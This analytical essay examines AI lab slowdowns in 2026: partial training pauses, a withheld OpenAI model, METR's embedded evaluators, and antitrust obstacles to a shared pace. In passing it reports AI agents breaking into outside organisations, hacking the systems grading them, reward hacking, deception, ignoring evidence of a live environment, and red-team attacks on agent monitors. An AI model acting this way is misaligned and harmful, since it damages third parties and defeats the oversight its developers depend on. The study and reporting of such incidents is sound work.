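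Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes the change in thinking at the labs to the Hugging Face attack, which happened a month before Coxon left. The attack also led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The state legislators' warning is in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

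Amodei's essay doesn't mention Coxon. According to Infobae, it gives two reasons for his change of mind: the recent speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face. His silence about Coxon is weak evidence that Coxon didn't influence him, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares has good reasons not to credit a man who has just accused his company of gambling with people's lives. The essay's contents are better evidence, because it is about 3,800 words long and includes a detailed plan for outside evaluators that Anthropic probably didn't develop in four days. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay and how strongly he worded it, but Amodei would probably have published something similar that autumn anyway.

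Coxon's effect on the public is much easier to see. His post had more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his message reached about a million. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British member of parliament proposed banning out-of-control AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) found that public attention to AI risk surged after the post, and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased it further.

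Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than the people who resigned before him. Most Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, so Coxon was speaking to a public that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

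If timing explains most of the attention Coxon's warning received, the replaceability argument applies to the warning as well as to his job. Another researcher might have resigned a month later and reached nearly as many people. But senators were negotiating over AI safety in early September, so attention mattered more then than it would have in October. Even so, no federal safety law followed before the election.

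Nobody has shown that Coxon's absence slowed Anthropic's pretraining. At Stanford he said, more cynically, that companies talk about slowing down only to placate their staff and avoid a "mass exodus". He offered no proof, and a company might want to slow down for its own reasons. But if he is right, executives care enough about losing staff to change what they say in public. Employees who could still leave would then have more influence than those who have already left, though they might have to threaten to resign together to change what companies do.

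## The delayed models of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon wanted the American labs to slow down together. Within three months of his resignation, OpenAI and Anthropic had each acted alone: OpenAI halted the rollout of one model, and Anthropic put off training another. These delays are the most direct test so far of the race to the top, because each company gave something up and its rivals could decide whether to follow.

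### Earlier models that labs held back

In February 2019 OpenAI decided that its text generator GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, because people might use it to mass-produce convincing fake text. Amodei led the research team that built it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months, while it looked for signs of misuse. But two graduate students published their own version of the full model that August, and Google had released a bigger model by the time OpenAI released the original in November.

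Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it to the public, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off anyway when it launched ChatGPT that November, and Google rushed out its own chatbot within months. Only approved users could try the first Claude, and the general public got access with Claude 2 in July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the race by a few months at most, while OpenAI got the most famous product in AI.

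Anthropic also delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, after its safety team warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were hurrying to release their own models. He called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. But testing took less than a week and found the model less capable than staff had feared, so the delay did the company little harm.

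The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026 lasted months and, by Amodei's estimate, used up much of Anthropic's lead. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. This time a rival also restricted some releases. By September OpenAI was giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's models had become dangerously good at hacking by then, so it may have had the same reasons as Anthropic and might have done this without Anthropic's example.

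### Why the summer's break-ins changed minds

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May, according to KTVU.

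Some causes were mundane. In one of Anthropic's cases, an outside company's misconfigured test environment let Claude reach the internet. The models' behaviour was harder to dismiss as a mistake. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model continued to treat its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model that earns its reward by passing a test may learn to cheat, or to attack the computer that does the grading. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents had been trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both companies' accounts.

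In his September essay, Amodei compared the OpenAI agents to a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought every lab should act as if the break-in had been its own.

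The incidents also gave Amodei an answer to an old objection. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act on their own or seriously deceive people, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous systems. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct. This is a good argument about alignment research, but some other work didn't have to wait. Anthropic is using its current delay partly to protect its model weights, which it could also have done with extra time in 2023.

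### The first partial pauses

In early June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. Tom's Hardware reported that the company would do so itself only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make such decisions, rather than private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within three months, both companies had paused some of their work without waiting for each other or for a government.

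OpenAI announced its pause first, after stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Most of the training had resumed by then. Since April Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security goals before returning to its old job.

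Both companies also built systems to catch misbehaving agents sooner. At OpenAI, an alert must reach the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the work stops automatically if they can't resolve it in that time. Anthropic's system scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from a test, and alerts a person.

A former OpenAI employee, Steven Adler, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. The August pauses were neither predictable nor verifiable. Each company was responding to its own accident, and a lab whose agents had not broken into anything had no similar reason to stop.

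### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September was an attempt to turn these improvised pauses into a plan. He called it pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who work inside it, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
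2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two need partners, and they depend on the first because no lab will slow down for long on a rival's word alone. An evaluator working inside the rival could confirm that it had slowed down.

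Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's government dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The two governments later set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is far short of agreeing on a pace. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

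### How the evaluators got in

Turning the promise into an arrangement took about a month of bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about what they had kept from evaluators. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR researchers were working inside the company.

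The six have company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material, or the details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

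Suppose METR finds that Anthropic skipped a safety check before a training run, and that the explanation involves a secret detail of the model's design. Anthropic could make METR remove that detail. METR could still publish that Anthropic had skipped the check, and complain if it thought the company had removed too much.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less information, answer narrow questions, and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A lab could therefore announce many outside evaluators while giving most of them little freedom. Labs also choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts because a lab can decline to invite back a group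 that embarrassed it.

Evaluators already had some experience of working across labs. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of the same kind of exercise, which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had carried out at OpenAI. This is good evidence that a safety practice can spread from one lab to another within months. However, METR had an interest in offering the exercise to both companies, so OpenAI may have been responding to METR as much as to Anthropic.

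UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent assessments through the White House accord. But an auditor who visits to check a company's controls will learn much less than someone with employee-level access. As far as is publicly known, Hassabis and Musk have not matched Altman's promise.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Greg Brockman later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and reassigned their engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

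On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about deception and unauthorised actions, and it never released that version. It had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the successor roughly tied Anthropic's newest public model.

OpenAI had a finished product that customers would have paid for, but held it back because of what its own staff had found. Critics had often predicted that the company would do the opposite. The delay lasted about seven weeks, and OpenAI kept its place at the frontier. It may have lost sales in October, but a release would also have been risky. OpenAI's agents had already caused the best-known AI accident of the year, and another could have led to lawsuits or emergency legislation. A purely commercial company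 might have made the same choice, but it would have been less likely to employ people to look for deception in the first place, so the intentions of OpenAI's safety researchers probably mattered here.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

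Delaying pretraining, unlike delaying a release, postpones the risks a model poses before its release. Once a lab has trained a model, staff can use it for research, thieves can steal it, and it can misbehave inside the company, even if the lab never releases it. Delaying pretraining therefore partly addresses the concern of employees who feared what unreleased models might do, although Anthropic already had several such models.

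UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have moved to security, monitoring, safeguards and similar work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and is replacing some outside suppliers' software with its own. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models' weights harder to steal.

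Much other work continued. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but far from all, of the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month it would otherwise have begun pretraining. Its staff can also keep using existing models to prepare the next one.

The company also adopted a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study a model before they use it to help build its successor.

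The 14-day rule can't slow Anthropic much. If a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one, they lose about two and a half days of work by using the old model for another 14 days. At the same rate, they would lose 10 to 15 days under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose. If the lab finished a new model every two months, that longer wait would also prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor. The 14-day rule is therefore more useful as a rehearsal for a longer wait than as a way to slow the company. It might show whether a company can separate safety research from capabilities research, which is often difficult because a technique for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful.

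### Twice as fast as a year before

Three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

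METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, mostly assisting human researchers, but considered that number very uncertain. Employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers little weight because they came from informal polls and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

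The overall estimate has weaknesses too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the removals, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

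If the estimate is right, the delay is small compared with the acceleration. In a year at double speed, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in 104 weeks. If it stopped all work for six weeks of that year, which it hasn't done, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. It would have to repeat the delay every year to keep even that modest reduction.

The training dates are also awkward for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic therefore seems to have finished training at least one new model in the weeks after Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down.

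thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. This is open to dispute, because the policy measures progress against the pace of 2018 to 2024, a different baseline from METR's. If she is right, the policy's recommendation on securing such models already applies to Anthropic. The company said that better protection of the weights was a main reason for its delay. The policy may therefore still have contributed to something like a pause, nine months after Anthropic removed the promise to pause from it.

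### What the delay has cost so far

Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and he describes a six-week delay as a substantial sacrifice. Leads among American labs are short, and he thinks Chinese developers rarely trail by more than a year. If Anthropic leads by three months, losing the full six weeks would halve its lead.

Google kept releasing models, putting out four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. By its own account, the last of them ranked first on a leading index of coding agents. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Hassabis's support for pacing had not made Google hold back its products. However, Google had trained these models before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases weren't an attempt to exploit it.

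There is no public evidence that Anthropic lost customers, but it is too early to expect any, since a model that starts pretraining in January instead of November won't reach customers until months afterward. If Anthropic's caution hurts its business, it will probably do so in 2027, when a rival may have a better model for a few weeks.

The announcement didn't seem to frighten investors away. Anthropic's shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below the offer price of $83, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9 percent and closed at $106.45, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. But a widely followed share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, and the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay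 of more than a month. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors were rewarding safety.

### What rivals copied

| Step | Who took it first | What rivals had done by early December | Main cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a powerful model to selected partners first | Anthropic, April | OpenAI did it with some models | Later sales |
| Pausing risky training after an incident | OpenAI, August | Anthropic disclosed a similar pause on 1 September | A few weeks of some training |
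| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, promised in September | OpenAI promised them; four other companies agreed only to outside assessments | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
| Withdrawing a finished model | OpenAI, September | Anthropic put new general releases on hold | Lost sales |
| Delaying pretraining | Anthropic, announced in November | No announced copy | Part of a short lead |
| A 14-day wait before a model helps build others | Anthropic, announced in November | No announced copy | A few days of faster research |

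The last two rows are unfinished because rivals had had less than a week to respond. In the other rows, the labs mostly copied measures that required little sacrifice. Embedded evaluators spread fastest, at least as a promise, and neither company had to slow down to admit them. thezvi thinks both companies have since found employee-like access expensive and annoying to provide.

OpenAI gave something up by pausing and by withdrawing Astra, but it took both steps before Anthropic delayed its own training. If either company followed the other's example in these cases, Anthropic followed OpenAI's. That is compatible with Amodei's theory, but it weakens the case that Anthropic has to lead.

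Anthropic and OpenAI may also have acted independently. Both had seen their agents break into other people's systems, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies that have similar accidents often take similar precautions. But Meta and Google had accidents too and didn't announce comparable pauses. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI employed most of the people who had signed the July statement on pacing. That fits Amodei's claim that worried staff are what makes safety competitive, though it doesn't show that anyone chose an employer because of these steps.

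### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

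They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide where a model stands. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower is better, and OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to a model's IQ. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs' figures are hard to compare because they calculate it differently. The choice of test text, for example, affects the result.

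Altman and Brockman complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply similar standards, and say that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". This is the problem in the gentler version of the two-lab example, where being careful makes sense only if the other lab is likely to be careful too. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity over time, which gives rivals some of the information they need. If its rivals did the same, each lab could see whether the others had slowed down. The statement leaves out the thresholds, the dates, and what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

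### Why the labs can't just agree on a pace

American antitrust law makes it dangerous for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on a schedule for slowing down, even if all three want to. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce as one of the most serious violations, and a good motive is rarely a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that this was an argument against the law itself, which they should take to Congress.

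If the three labs agreed not to start pretraining before March, a business customer could claim that the agreement had deprived it of better or cheaper models and sue for three times its losses. The labs would have trouble defending themselves by arguing that the models were dangerous. An agreement on how to test for that danger would be much safer legally, since companies often set technical standards together, but it would do less to slow the race.

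Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, an arrangement the carmakers had presented as cooperation on a public problem. AI companies could also misuse an agreement on pace to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor while citing safety.

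The government support that Amodei asks for would in practice mean an antitrust waiver for an agreement on pace. The labs have good reason to want one before they agree on anything. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would help, but customers and state governments could still sue, so a dependable waiver would require a statute. The government could also set the pace itself, without any agreement between the companies.

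Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from acting alone. Google could delay its next training run, adopt the 14-day wait or invite METR in, as long as it decided independently. The legal problem therefore explains why the labs have no common schedule, but not why those that praised pacing in September have done such different amounts of it since.

### Is the delay more than publicity?

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against taking the delay seriously. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to continue. Anthropic's products meanwhile arrived on schedule. It adds that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits it can't prove that anybody planned this. It considers the 14-day wait even weaker, because Anthropic draws the line between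 capabilities work and exempt safety work, and hasn't said that anyone checks it.

Some of this is persuasive. The delay is short, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and the announcement brought the company a lot of favourable attention eleven days after its listing. But the timing partly counts in Anthropic's favour. In October it had told investors about the delay, among the risks to its business, when discouraging them could have lowered the offering price. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to tell investors first. False statements in a prospectus are also legally dangerous, which is why the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

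Amodei rejects the charge that the delay is trivial, arguing that a few weeks matter a great deal when labs are only months apart. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times before. He largely agrees with critics that outsiders should not trust the company to restrain itself. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes, and he offers the delay as a first step towards rules that would bind everybody.

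Six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic with the right to publish what they find about its practices, so the complaint that nobody can check the delay may also be out of date. They could probably tell whether a large training run had started, and they could look at how the company applies the 14-day rule. Anthropic hasn't said it will ask them to confirm either point, though it could do so in January with almost no effort or expense.
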